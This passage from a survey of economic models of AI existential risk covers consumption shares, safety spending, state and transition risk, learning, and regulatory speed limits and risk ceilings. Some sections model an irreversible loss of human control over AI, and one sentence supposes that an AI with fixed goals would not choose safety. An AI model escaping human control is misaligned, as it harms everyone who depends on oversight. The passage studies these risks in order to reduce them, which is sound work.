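where C is today's consumption relative to subsistence, g is growth with AI, and ρ is the discount rate on welfare. Growth and time preference matter only through their ratio. The table gives the share in percent for two kinds of risk.

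| Growth with AI | 10% risk at once, ρ = 1% | ρ = 3% | ρ = 5% | Certain extinction after 100 years, ρ = 1% | ρ = 3% | ρ = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 79 | 71 | 69 | over 99 | 58 | 11 |
| 10% | 87 | 76 | 72 | over 99 | 70 | 14 |
| 30% | 98 | 87 | 81 | over 99 | 92 | 27 |

Faster growth raises the share because people have more to lose. Time preference has a modest effect on the value of removing an immediate risk, but a very large effect if extinction is a century away. At a time preference rate of 5 percent a year, the years after the first hundred carry less than 1 percent of the total weight.

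Giving up 87 percent of consumption is less extreme than it sounds in an economy that grows by 30 percent a year, since seven years of growth would make up for it. The first few years would still be terrible, because people would be living on about an eighth of what they consume today.

Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety, and cite an estimate of $50 million for 2020. Spending was tiny compared with these shares, but the comparison doesn't show how much to spend. The shares are what people would pay to remove the whole risk, and the model doesn't include how much risk a given sum would remove. Jones's later model, in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, includes this effect of spending on risk.

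### Risk per year and risk per step

In Jones's models, a world without AI faces no risk of extinction. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025; working paper, revised again in January 2026) instead assumes that if a dangerous technology already exists, the risk remains even if technology stops advancing.

These models treat state risks and transition risks separately. A state risk comes from remaining in a dangerous condition, so it adds up year by year. A transition risk comes from taking a new step, such as building the first superintelligent AI, and waiting doesn't increase it. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) traces the distinction to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who called transition risks step risks.

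According to the 2024 version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper, faster progress can lower the total state risk for two reasons. Society spends less time at each level of technology, and it becomes rich sooner, which makes it willing to give up more for safety.

A simplified example shows how faster progress reduces one kind of risk and increases the other. Suppose humanity will be safe once its technology has improved 7.4-fold, and until then faces a state risk of 0.2 percent a year. Suppose also that the steps along the way become more dangerous in proportion to the speed of progress, because people have less time to test each one.

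| Growth of technology | Years until safe | Total state risk | Total transition risk | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 200 | 33% | 2% | 35% |
| 2% | 100 | 18% | 5% | 22% |
| 4% | 50 | 10% | 10% | 18% |
| 8% | 25 | 5% | 18% | 22% |

In this example, the safest growth rate is 4 percent. Below that rate, faster growth makes people both richer and safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the safest rate is typically above zero and "may easily be high". The safest rate in the example depends on how much speed adds to the danger of each step. If speed added nothing, faster growth would always be safer. Nobody has a good measurement of this effect for AI.

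Safety spending can also change the state risk. As Growiec and Prettner summarize the model, the hazard rate is

m × C^ε × x^β

where C is consumption, x is the share of output that society does not set aside for safety, and m, ε and β are constants. Humanity survives in the long run only if x falls toward zero fast enough. A rich society may choose this path for the reason that makes Jones's planner cautious, which is that extra consumption adds little to an already comfortable life. Growiec and Prettner worry that an AI with fixed goals would not make the same choice.

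Background risk can change Jones's results considerably. Growiec and Prettner cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of extinction by 2100, with 10 percentage points due to AI. That leaves nearly 7 points for other causes, or roughly 0.1 percent a year. If AI removed this background risk, the acceptable one-off risk for growth of 10 percent and an η of 2 would rise from 5.0 to 9.6 percent. But AI could also increase these other risks, for example by helping someone design a deadly pathogen, which would lower the acceptable risk.

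### An integrated assessment model without a catastrophe

The research organization Epoch AI took the term "integrated assessment model" from climate economics for its own model of AI and the economy. Epoch AI (2025), in *GATE*, linked three modules:

- The first turns investment in chips, data centers and research into effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms.
- The second turns effective compute into the share of work tasks that AI can do, and how efficiently it does them.
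- The third turns automation into output, part of which goes back into AI investment.

The feedback loop in GATE mostly reinforces growth, unlike the one in DICE, where damage lowers output. Scarce resources and the cost of expanding quickly can still slow growth. None of the modules, as Epoch AI describes them, includes a chance of extinction or any other AI catastrophe. The planner maximizes the present value of consumption, so we cannot use GATE to judge whether faster AI development is worth a given risk.

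GATE's standard version assumes perfect foresight, like a best-guess run of DICE. In an optional add-on, investors are uncertain about how much computing power automation requires and update their beliefs as they see results. The add-on therefore covers uncertainty about the benefits of AI but not about its dangers.

### Why a table of cases is not a probability distribution

Growiec and Prettner's main tables each combine five growth rates, four discount rates and four values of η, for a total of 80 cases. DICE-2023's table of discount rates is a smaller exercise of the same kind. Such tables show which inputs matter, but the share of cases with a given result is not a probability. Replacing the cases for an η of 0.7 with cases for an η of 3 would make AI look worse without adding any evidence.

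Crost and Traeger's objection to averaging the policies from separate runs applies here too. In Jones's first model with an η of 1, the best period of AI use is 40 years if the yearly risk of extinction is 1 percent and zero if it is 2 percent, which averages to 20 years. But a planner who thinks the two risks equally likely and must choose a single period in advance does best with about 7.5 years. Over that period, consumption doubles and the chance of extinction is 11 percent.

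The second model is easier to use when the risk, δ, is uncertain, because expected welfare is proportional to 1 − δ and so only the mean of δ matters. With an η of 2, the limit on δ for a singularity without longer lives is 7.1 percent, between the median (5 percent) and the mean (16.2 percent) of AI researchers' answers in 2023.

The mean risk is enough only if the risk is unrelated to the benefits. Jones thinks they are linked, because an AI powerful enough to transform growth is also the most likely to threaten humanity. A random-sampling version of his model would therefore have to draw growth and risk from a joint distribution.

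### When policy sets the growth rate

In DICE, climate policy changes consumption by a few percent, and productivity growth comes from outside the model. The planner can therefore use nearly the same discount rates for every policy. In the AI models, society chooses how fast to grow, so the discount rate changes with the choice.

With Growiec and Prettner's preferred inputs, the Ramsey rule gives a discount rate of 5.6 percent a year without AI (3 + 1.5 × 1.75) and 48 percent with it (3 + 1.5 × 30). A guaranteed $100 in 20 years is worth $32 today without AI and less than a cent with it. Neither rate can be used to compare the two futures, because each is calculated as if society had already chosen one of them. Jones, like Growiec and Prettner, avoids this problem by calculating total welfare separately for each future.

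The problem returns when someone converts the difference in welfare into consumption. With Jones's utility function and an η of 2, people today would give up 5.7 percent of their consumption to remove a 1 percent risk of extinction, and people ten times as rich would give up 41 percent.

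## A Monte Carlo estimate of what to spend against AI extinction risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) models the risk of extinction as depending on how much society spends to reduce it. He assumes that society will develop AI and asks what share of output it should spend each year on making AI less dangerous. Because nobody knows the model's inputs, he also draws them at random, as Hope did in PAGE.

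Jones starts from the COVID-19 pandemic. The United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP to limit a disease that killed roughly 0.3 percent of those at risk, and many experts think AI is at least that dangerous. He doesn't claim that 4 percent was the right amount. His second calculation uses the value of a statistical life, which American agencies set at about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual GDP per capita. Spread over two decades, that is about 5 percent of GDP a year.

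Other economists have used similar methods to justify spending large sums against catastrophes. Martin and Pindyck found that people would pay 10 percent or more of a year's consumption to avoid major pandemics. Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more spending against catastrophes, without appealing to the distant future. Jones's main results also count only people alive today.

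### What the money buys

In the model, the catastrophe can happen only once, at the end of a period of T years. Until then, society spends a share s of its income each year on safety. The chance of extinction is

δ(s) = (1 − φ) × δ0 + φ × δ0 × (1 − ξ)^(T × s)

Here δ0 is the risk if society spends nothing, and φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove. T × s is total spending, measured in years of GDP, and ξ is the fraction of the removable risk that spending one year's GDP would eliminate. Jones's central values are 1 percent for δ0, one half for both φ and ξ, and 10 years for T. Spending one year's GDP then lowers the risk from 1 to 0.75 percent, spending a second year's lowers it to 0.625 percent, and no amount of spending lowers it below 0.5 percent.

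A life valued at $10 million equals about 180 years of average American consumption, at $56,000 a year. Jones assumes a 40-year-old with 40 years left to live. When the danger arrives ten years later, only 30 of those years remain, so he scales the 180 down to 135. Discounting at about 1 percent a year reduces that to 122.

Society should raise spending until the last dollar does as much good by cutting the risk as it would have done as consumption. With an elasticity of marginal utility of 2 and the other central values, the condition is

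(1 − s)^(−2) = 423 × δ0 × e^(−6.93s)

The left side is the value of a dollar of consumption, which rises as people have less to live on. The right side is the value of the safety a dollar buys, which falls as spending removes more of the risk. (The 6.93 is −10 × ln 0.5, and the 423 is 6.93 × 0.5 × 122.) At a risk of 1 percent, the two sides are equal when s is 15.8 percent. That much spending removes two-thirds of the removable risk and leaves a 0.67 percent chance of extinction. If the risk is below about 0.24 percent, even the first dollar isn't worth spending.

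### Ten million draws

Jones then drew five inputs at random, 10 million times, and solved for the best share in each draw. Each input has a uniform distribution, so all values within its range are equally likely.

| Input | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without spending, δ0 | 1% | 0 to 2% |
| Share of the risk that money can remove, φ | 0.5 | 0 to 1 |
| Fraction of that removed by one year's GDP, ξ | 0.5 | 0 to 0.99 |
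| Value of a life | $10 million | $5 million to $15 million |
| Years until the danger arrives, T | 10 | 5 to 20 |

The best share averages 8.1 percent of GDP over the draws, with a median of 6.4 percent. It is zero in 33.1 percent of draws and at least 1 percent in 65.1 percent. Very few draws fall in between, because the best share climbs steeply once any spending is worthwhile.

In a second set of draws, Jones gave some weight to a future population as large as today's, and the mean rose to 18.4 percent. In a third, he let the risk go up to 10 percent, and the mean rose to 20.7 percent.

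The results have been stable since the first drafts. A version from January 2025 already has the 15.8 percent figure, and Jones's slides of August 2025 use the same formula and inputs as the March draft described here. Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, still gives slightly more than 8 percent. The abstract of the published chapter, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, makes the more cautious claim that most scenarios justify spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year. Later work such as *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) cites that claim.

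### Why random draws lowered the answer

Using random draws instead of mean inputs doubled PAGE09's estimate of the social cost of carbon. In Jones's model, random draws lower the recommended spending from 15.8 percent at the central values to 8.1 percent, even though each central value is at or near the middle of its range. The next table shows how the recommended share changes when one input changes and the rest keep their central values.

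| Input | At a low value | At a high value |
|---|---|---|
| Risk (0.5% or 2%) | 8.3 | 23.2 |
| Share money can remove (0.2 or 0.8) | 5.9 | 20.8 |
| Fraction removed by one year's GDP (0.2 or 0.8) | 7.2 | 12.5 |
| Value of a life ($5 million or $15 million) | 8.3 | 20.2 |
| Years until the danger arrives (5 or 20) | 16.9 | 10.2 |

Halving the value of a life lowers the best share to spend by 7.5 points, while raising it by half adds only 4.4 points. Changing the share of the risk that spending can remove has a similar effect. Climate damage rises faster as the inputs get worse, so extreme draws pull up the average. The best share to spend rises more slowly as its inputs increase, because each further dollar removes less risk and is harder for people to give up.

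The best share to spend is highest at an intermediate value of ξ, the effectiveness of spending. If money does little, most of it is wasted, and if it does a lot, a small sum is enough. Jones's central value happens to lie near the peak, so nearly any other draw of ξ gives a lower share.

### The average of the best policies

The two kinds of model also average different things. Hope averaged the harm from a tonne of carbon dioxide. Jones finds the best policy for each draw and then averages those policies, a procedure that Crost and Traeger criticized in climate models. A small example shows that the choice of what to average matters for AI risk too.

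Suppose the risk of extinction is either 0.1 or 1.9 percent, with equal odds, and the other inputs have their central values. A society that knew the risk was 0.1 percent should spend nothing, and one that knew it was 1.9 percent should spend 22.7 percent of GDP. A society that doesn't know which risk it faces should spend 15.8 percent, the same as if the risk were certain to be 1 percent. This is because the expected loss is the risk multiplied by the value of the lives at stake, so it depends only on the average risk. Averaging the two spending levels instead gives 11.3 percent, which wrongly suggests that uncertainty about the risk is a reason to spend less.

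Uncertainty about other inputs does lower the best share. Jones doesn't report the single share that maximizes expected welfare over all his distributions at once, but his formulas give about 10.6 percent. Uncertainty itself therefore accounts for a little over 5 points of the fall from 15.8 to 8.1 percent, and averaging policies accounts for about 2.5 points. Most of the effect of uncertainty comes from ξ, which on its own would lower the best share to 11.9 percent. Heavy spending is less worthwhile when someone can't tell whether the money will do almost nothing or whether a tenth of it would have been enough.

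### Ten years of spending for the price of one

All the figures so far depend on an apparent mistake in the units of time. At the central inputs, society spends 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years, or 1.58 years of GDP in total, to reduce the risk by 0.33 percentage points. If a life is worth 122 years of consumption, that reduction is worth 0.0033 × 122, or about 0.41 years. A planner should not spend this much, because the cost is nearly four times the benefit.

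The problem is that the number 1 stands for two different amounts. Jones sets income to 1 and counts a year's GDP as 1/T, so the 1 must be income over the whole ten-year period. In the value of life, however, the 1 is a single year's consumption. Measured in ten-year periods of consumption, a life is worth 18, not 180. The model therefore counts the benefits of ten years of safety spending but only one year of the cost.

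Jones's shortcut formula has the same problem. It starts with a willingness to pay 60 percent of one year's GDP to remove all the removable risk, then subtracts 20 percentage points because spending is imperfectly effective, which leaves 40 percent. Jones treats this as the share to spend every year. Over ten years, that would cost four years' GDP for a benefit worth at most 0.6 of a year's GDP. His rough calculation, which values a life at $10 million, avoids this problem because it divides the total by the number of years. Jones writes in the working-paper abstract that the model supports this calculation, but the model leaves out nine-tenths of the cost.

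The last column of the table charges for all ten years of spending, which replaces 423 with 42.3 in the condition for the best share. This recalculation does not appear in any version of Jones's paper. Both columns give the best yearly share of GDP, in percent, using his central values for everything except the risk.

| Risk without spending | Cost of one year, as in the draft | Cost of all ten years |
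|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.3 | 0 |
| 1% | 15.8 | 0 |
| 2% | 23.2 | 0 |
| 5% | 32.6 | 8.3 |
| 10% | 39.5 | 15.8 |

With the full cost included, the first dollar at a 1 percent risk buys only 42 cents' worth of safety. Spending becomes worthwhile once the risk passes about 2.4 percent, which is above the top of Jones's main range.

Redoing the random draws this way changes the results just as much. By a rough calculation, optimal spending would be zero in about 85 percent of the draws, and the mean would fall from 8.1 to about 0.5 percent of GDP. That mean averages the best policy for each draw, and a planner who had to choose one share of GDP for all the draws would spend nothing. If the risk can go up to 10 percent, optimal spending is still zero in about half of the draws, but the mean is about 4 percent of GDP, and the best single share is about the same.

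The correction does not rule out large budgets for AI safety. By Gilson's figures, 1 percent of American GDP is more than $310 billion, so 8.3 percent would be about $2.6 trillion a year. Giving weight to the next generation also raises the amount worth spending. Jones's modest version of this triples the value of what extinction would destroy, and with the full cost included it justifies spending 2.7 percent of GDP at a 1 percent risk. But at Jones's central values, a 1 percent risk to people alive today is no longer enough to justify a large budget. The case now requires a risk of several percent, some concern for future people, or spending that reduces the risk more effectively than Jones assumes.

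A smaller problem with units biases the results in the same direction. The model has no investment or government, so income equals consumption. Jones measures the value of life against consumption of $56,000 per person but describes the results as shares of GDP, which is about $85,000 per person. Strictly, the results are shares of consumption, and the equivalent shares of GDP are about a third lower.

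### How much risk to put in

Jones calls his range for the risk "relatively conservative". He cites the 2023 survey of AI researchers, whose median answers were 5 or 10 percent depending on the question, but his main draws never go above 2 percent. His wider range, up to 10 percent, has a mean of 5 percent, which equals the lower survey median and is far below the survey's mean of 16.2 percent. The choice of range mattered less when the model undercounted the cost, because nearly any risk justified heavy spending, but with the full cost it determines whether any spending is justified.

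*Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, a conference discussion by Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, also gives reasons to doubt the survey answers. Besides the effect of wording, people tend to overstate small probabilities and to judge vivid dangers more likely. Lashkari also quotes critics who say that organizations worried about extinction funded and phrased the survey. These objections don't show that the true risk is below 2 percent, but they make a cautious range easier to defend.

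A uniform distribution represents this kind of ignorance badly. It makes 1.9 percent as likely as 0.1 percent and 2.1 percent impossible. It also puts only 5 percent of the draws below 0.1 percent, although the skeptics' median in the forecasting tournament's follow-up was close to 0.1 percent. Estimates that differ by factors of ten or a hundred are better described by a skewed distribution, whose mean and median can lead to very different policies.

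The gap appears when someone samples the risk as a chain of events. Suppose extinction requires four steps, and the probability of each is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 percent, independently of the others. If all four were 50 percent, the risk would be 6.25 percent. Multiplying four random draws also gives a mean risk of 6.25 percent, but the median is about 2.5 percent, because one low probability is enough to make the product small. In Jones's model with the full cost included, a risk of 6.25 percent justifies spending 10.7 percent of GDP, while a risk of 2.5 percent justifies 0.6 percent.

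The mean is the right number for the spending decision, as in the example with risks of 0.1 and 1.9 percent. But the mean depends heavily on how many high draws the modeler allows.

### Inputs that probably move together

Jones draws every input independently, as Hope mostly did in PAGE09. But a link between the size of the risk and the effectiveness of spending could matter a great deal. If advanced AI turns out to be very dangerous, the likely reason is that nobody knows how to control it, and then money may not help much.

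Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 1 or 9 percent, and the share of it that money can remove is equally likely to be 25 or 75 percent. If the two are unrelated, the removable risk averages 2.5 percent, and the best level of spending is 8.3 percent of GDP with the full cost included. If the high risk always comes with the low share, the removable risk averages 1.5 percent, and the best level of spending falls to 2.7 percent of GDP. The opposite link is also possible, because a large risk might come from simple carelessness, which money could fix quickly.

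There is hardly any evidence on what safety spending achieves, and Jones listed this among his open questions in July 2025. In the March draft he suggests a lower bound for spending of 1.8 percent of GDP, based on a risk of 1 percent and a guess that spending 1 percent more on safety would reduce the risk by 0.01 percent of its level. In the July slides he gets the same 1.8 percent from a risk of 0.1 percent and an effect ten times as large. These two changes cancel exactly, so the unchanged result is not evidence that the bound is reliable. Including the full cost of a ten-year period would lower the bound to about 0.18 percent.

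Lashkari suggests that society might be averse to ambiguity, which means that it prepares for the worst plausible probability when it can't settle on one. If the risk could be either 1 or 9 percent, such a society acts as if it were 9 percent and spends 14.7 percent of GDP instead of 8.3. Whether this aversion raises spending depends on which input is ambiguous. If the spending might not reduce the risk at all, the worst case is that any money spent is wasted, so a society that prepares only for the worst case spends nothing.

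### Are eight billion deaths eight billion times one death?

In *Existential AI risk* (2025), the Yale economist Judith Chevalier questions whether the value of a statistical life, which reflects small, separate risks, can be scaled up to extinction. She looks at asteroids, another danger that could kill everyone and that no country can remove only for itself.

She estimates a 2.4 in a million chance each year of an asteroid disaster fatal to the United States or a large part of it. She guesses that American spending since 2015, generously put at $3 billion, has halved that risk. Over ten years, this saves about 4,100 American lives on average, or roughly $0.75 million per life. Jones's comparable figure is $7.5 million.

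Her estimate is probably too low, because it counts an asteroid that destroys one American city as if it killed the whole population. Leaving out those smaller asteroids raises the figure to about $1.2 million, still a sixth of Jones's. The comparison shows what governments have been willing to pay, which may not be what they should pay. Chevalier suggests that the public may find very small probabilities hard to judge. In a 2023 poll she cites, 60 percent of Americans wanted asteroid defense to be the space agency's top priority, so indifference doesn't seem to explain the low spending.

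She also expects countries to let others pay. Europe spends about half as much per person on asteroid defense as the United States does, and the rest of the world spends almost nothing. The problem is worse with AI, because a country can also profit from developing the technology faster while others hold back. Jones's model leaves this out because a single representative person pays for all the safety and receives all the benefit.

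Finally, Lashkari questions whether society can choose safety spending separately from the pace of AI development. Most proposals for reducing the danger would also change that pace, so society would give up growth as well as spend money. He puts American investment in AI at about 1 percent of GDP in 2025, and spending on climate mitigation at 0.6 to 1.2 percent. A safety budget of 8 percent would be several times as large as either. The exponential formula assumes that society could spend that much without running short of researchers or useful projects.

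## AI models in which society learns about the danger

In Jones's spending model, society learns nothing about the danger of AI while there is still time to act. In some recursive climate models, the planner learns about climate sensitivity over time. A few economic models of AI also include learning, but they differ in whether society can learn how dangerous AI is without using it.

### Learning by waiting

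*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy whose sectors can each switch from an old technology to AI. AI makes output grow faster, but there is a probability p that a disaster is coming. If so, it strikes at a random time, at a rate of λ per year. It does lasting harm only in sectors that already use AI and cannot switch back.

Each year without a disaster is good news, so p falls:

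dp/dt = −λ × p × (1 − p)

If p starts at 20 percent and λ is 5 percent a year, p falls to 8 percent after 20 years and 3 percent after 40. The planner solves a continuous-time Bellman equation with p as a state variable, so the model is recursive in the same sense as Lemoine and Rudik's version of DICE.

In the example below, a sector should switch to AI once

Q_N − Q_O > p × λ × η × [Q_O / (ρ − g_O) + (d − 1) × Q_N / (ρ − g_N)]

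Here Q_N and Q_O are the sector's output with AI and with the old technology, g_N and g_O are their growth rates, and ρ is the discount rate. η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back, and d is the damage as a multiple of the sector's output with AI. The left side is this year's gain from AI. The right side is the chance that a disaster strikes this year and traps the sector, multiplied by what a trapped sector loses from then on. Waiting is worthwhile only because some harm is irreversible. If every sector could switch back, η would be zero, and each should adopt AI as soon as it was more productive.

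The table applies this rule to an example from the paper. The discount rate is 4 percent, output with the old technology grows by 2 percent a year, half of the sectors that use AI cannot switch back, and damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output.

| Years until the best policy uses AI in | AI growth of 2.6% | AI growth of 3.8% |
|---|---|---|
| The least dangerous sector | 18 | 9 |
| Half of all sectors | 35 | 48 |
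| All sectors | 43 | 59 |

Faster growth makes adoption start earlier but finish later. Early on, the speed at which AI overtakes the old technology matters most. Later, the size of the possible loss matters more, because damage grows with AI's abilities. With growth of 3.8 percent, a permanent loss counts as much as 500 years of loss at today's level, compared with 71 years at 2.6 percent. This result depends on growth staying below the discount rate, so the model does not apply to the 30 percent growth that Growiec and Prettner considered.

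Private firms would adopt AI too fast, because they count only the damage they suffer themselves. In one version of the example, firms in the most dangerous sector count damage of 2.2 times output rather than 5 times. With the lower growth rate, they would adopt AI after about 31 years instead of 43. A uniform tax on AI use can help by delaying adoption everywhere, but it can't change the order in which sectors adopt. It therefore can't produce the best outcome if the sectors that do the most social harm are the ones where firms themselves would suffer the least damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest banning AI in the most dangerous sectors until p is low enough.

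They based their 20 percent on a survey of AI experts whose median estimate of existential risk was about 10 percent, and doubled that figure to include lesser harms. But their model doesn't describe extinction well. In the model, gradual adoption helps because sectors that haven't adopted AI escape the damage, which they wouldn't if everyone died. The disaster also occurs at the same rate however many sectors use AI, so slower adoption wouldn't make extinction any less likely.

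### Learning by using AI

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, a draft of an article published in 2025, questions the assumption that time alone brings the news. In his two-period model, each unit of AI use brings a benefit b. If AI is harmful, it also does damage d, which is larger than b. The chance that society discovers the harm after the first period equals x, the share of the economy that uses AI. If no warning comes, the probability of harm falls from p to

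p × (1 − x) / [p × (1 − x) + (1 − p)]

If nobody uses AI, x is zero and society learns nothing.

When society can undo adoption, it should use AI everywhere at once as long as

p < (1 + β) × b / (d + β × b)

where β is the weight on the second period. (The draft prints a minus sign in the denominator, but its own welfare calculation gives a plus.) If b is 1, d is 4 and β is 0.9, the limit is 39 percent. Without learning, it would be 25 percent. Society should accept an expected loss in the first period because it can stop if it finds harm.

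When society can't undo adoption, wider use still makes a warning more likely, but it also leaves less to save when the warning comes, so partial adoption is often best. The next table gives the best percentage of the economy to have using AI in the first period, with the same b, d and β. In the rows for waiting, society has a 50 percent chance of discovering harm however much it uses AI.

| How society learns | Can it undo adoption? | 20% chance of harm | 27% chance of harm |
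|---|---|---|---|
| By using AI | Yes | 100 | 100 |
| By using AI | No | 69 | 45 |
| By waiting | Yes | 100 | 0 |
| By waiting | No | 0 | 0 |

If adoption is irreversible and the chance of harm is 20 percent, the best share to adopt is 69 percent when warnings come from use and zero when they come with time. Changing this assumption turns one paper's advice into the other's. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that warnings come with time, arguing that people can recognize many misuses before AI is widely used. They accept that early adoption may also help society learn, but leave that case to future work.

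Whether it makes sense to learn about AI's dangers by using it probably depends on the harm. Gans is mainly concerned with job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, which people can observe and survive. If the harm is extinction, learning by use makes no sense, because nobody would be left to act on the result.

### A hazard rate that policy can change

Acemoglu and Lensman take λ as given. Environmental economists have long studied catastrophes whose hazard rate depends on a stock that the planner controls, such as pollution. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) places its AI model in this tradition, citing Maureen Cropper's *Regulating Activities with Catastrophic Environmental Effects* (1976) and later work such as *Optimal Management with Potential Regime Shifts* (2011) by Stephen Polasky and colleagues.

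A fixed hazard rate works like a higher discount rate, which is how Stern's team used its 0.1 percent rate. If the hazard rate rises with a stock, each extra unit of that stock lowers the chance of reaching every later year, so the planner has a reason to spend money now to keep the stock low. The tipping point in DSICE has the same structure, because warming raises its hazard rate.

Gan adds a stock of safety knowledge that lowers the hazard rate. In his model, an AI lab divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. Capability, F, rises from 0, where AI fully automates software engineering, to 1, where it outperforms top human experts at virtually all mental tasks. The catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control over AI, and its hazard rate per month is

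hazard rate = [h(F) + k(F) × F′] × e^(−S)

Here h is the monthly hazard of operating a model of capability F, k is the hazard per unit of capability gained, F′ is the speed of progress, and S is safety knowledge. So h is a state risk and k is a transition risk, a distinction that Trammell and Aschenbrenner also make. In Gan's model, total transition risk doesn't depend on the speed of progress, so slowing down reduces the danger only if the extra time produces enough safety knowledge or lets people prepare in some other way.

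Each increase of 0.69 in S halves the hazard rate. How fast S grows depends on the productivity of safety research, which nobody knows. More computing power makes S grow faster, but with diminishing returns. In Gan's scenario, raising the share for safety research from 5 to 100 percent makes S grow only 2.7 times as fast.

### Safety research first

A regulator in Gan's model wants to promise that the monthly hazard rate will never exceed a set ceiling, and that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months later than it would at full speed. The second promise is meant to prevent a rival from taking the lead.

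Keeping both promises requires a minimum amount of safety knowledge. In the scenario, the ceiling on the hazard rate is 0.0492 a month. Without safety knowledge, just operating the final model would carry a hazard rate of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling, which would have to be halved about 5.8 times. At the productivity Gan fitted to his scenario, a lab that used all its computing power for safety research would need 2.9 months for each halving, or about 17 months in total. It has at most 30 months, 18 for development at full speed and 12 of delay. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as the fitted value, no policy can keep both promises.

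One policy works even if productivity is only 69 percent of the fitted value. The lab spends all its computing power on safety research for the first year, then follows the full-speed development path one year late. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so capability research needs only 12.5 percent of it instead of 50 percent, and the rest goes to safety. The next table compares this policy with full speed and with the cheapest policy of the same type for a regulator who is sure that productivity is at least the fitted value.

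| Policy | Lowest productivity that keeps both promises, % of fitted value | Chance of catastrophe | Loss of five-year services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | | 75% | 0 |
| One year of safety research first | 69 | 8% | 13% |
| 7.5 months of safety research first | 100 | 8% | 4.1% |

The 13 percent cost is an average over five years. It comes early, since customers get no service for the first 30 months. The 8 percent in the second row assumes productivity is 69 percent of the fitted value, while the 75 percent assumes the full value. At the full value, doing a year of safety research first would reduce the risk to 2 percent.

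Gan stresses that the scenario's main inputs are judgments by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, rather than estimates from data. The group judged that development at full speed would take 18 months and carry a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, and that a rival would need about a year to catch up. It also judged that outside safety assessments with a cap on risk would lower the chance of catastrophe to about 40 percent. Gan treated this reduction as the effect of a 12-month pause and set the productivity of safety research to match it. The low risk in his results therefore comes partly from the group's belief that an extra year of safety work helps a great deal.

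The 57 and 69 percent limits stay the same if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 10 percent and the ceiling is lowered to match. But if full-speed development takes 36 months instead of 18, the policy reduces five-year services by 43 percent. If half of what the lab learns from early models no longer protects the final one, the policy requires productivity of at least 107 percent of the fitted value. The case for doing safety research first therefore depends on early lessons still applying to much stronger models.

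### A guarantee in place of a distribution

Jones drew the effectiveness of safety spending at random. Gan instead looks for a rule that stays within both limits at every level of research productivity the regulator can't rule out. Nobody has measured this productivity, which is how much a month of safety research lowers the hazard rate, so any distribution would be a guess. On a fixed development path, higher productivity always lowers the hazard rate, so the regulator only has to check the lowest value and needs evidence for that one number instead of a whole distribution. Like minimax regret, this approach uses no probabilities, but it tests a policy against fixed limits instead of comparing it with the best policy for each case.

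The guarantee depends heavily on that lowest value. If a regulator thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that productivity is half the fitted value, it can't guarantee that both limits will be met, though a planner who weighed outcomes by their probabilities might barely change policy. In practice, the regulator has to judge how likely different values are to decide which ones to rule out.

Staying within the ceiling doesn't guarantee a low total risk either. A lab that stayed exactly at the ceiling for 30 months would face a 77 percent chance of catastrophe. A ceiling can also increase the danger if safety research is weak. In one test, Gan set the productivity of safety research at a quarter of the fitted value and adjusted the hazards so that full speed still carried a 75 percent risk. A lab that slowed down to respect the ceiling took up to 52 months longer, and the risk rose to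 95 percent because people were exposed to dangerous models for much longer.

The regulator in this model commits to a rule at the start and never observes the true productivity of safety research. The research makes AI safer but doesn't reveal that productivity, so the model lacks the kind of learning found in recursive climate models. The model does give a value for better evidence that arrives before the regulator commits. If such evidence raised the lowest plausible productivity from 69 to 100 percent of the fitted value, the loss would fall from 13 to 4.1 percent of five-year services.

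### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) let people learn both by using a technology and by waiting. A firm chooses how far to scale up the technology and can't reverse the choice. The firm may know more than the regulator, and it cares less about harm to society or gains more from success. Koh and Sanguanmoo ask which rule gives society the best result in the worst case, given that the regulator can't be sure what the firm knows or how far its interests differ from society's in this way.

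The regulator should set an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the firm may scale up by each date. The cap follows the path the regulator would choose if it controlled the technology, and it changes as the regulator learns more. No rule can guarantee a better result, because the firm might know no more than the regulator does. If the firm does know more, it may go slower than the limit. This can only help society on average, because news bad enough to stop an overeager firm is also a good reason for society to stop.

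The earlier *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) recommends a fixed tax on research up to a hard quota, in a model where knowledge comes only from developing the technology. The new result also covers a regulator who can't commit to a rule in advance. If the technology has a finite number of levels, the adaptive limit is the only one of the rules with the best guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to replace.

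Unlike Gan's regulator, this one still needs a probability that the technology is harmful. It assumes the worst only about what the firm knows and wants. The theorem gives the form of the rule but not the right speed, which depends on how quickly evidence arrives. Koh and Sanguanmoo extend the model to a dangerous technology that may become safe over time, but is less likely to if the firm has already scaled it up a lot. The speed limit then allows time for safety research as well as for learning.

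### What people can learn before a catastrophe

The parallel with climate learning is weakest for extinction, because an extinction leaves nobody to learn from it. By contrast, each year's temperature is another noisy measurement of the same climate sensitivity, and a government that learns the sensitivity is high can still cut emissions.

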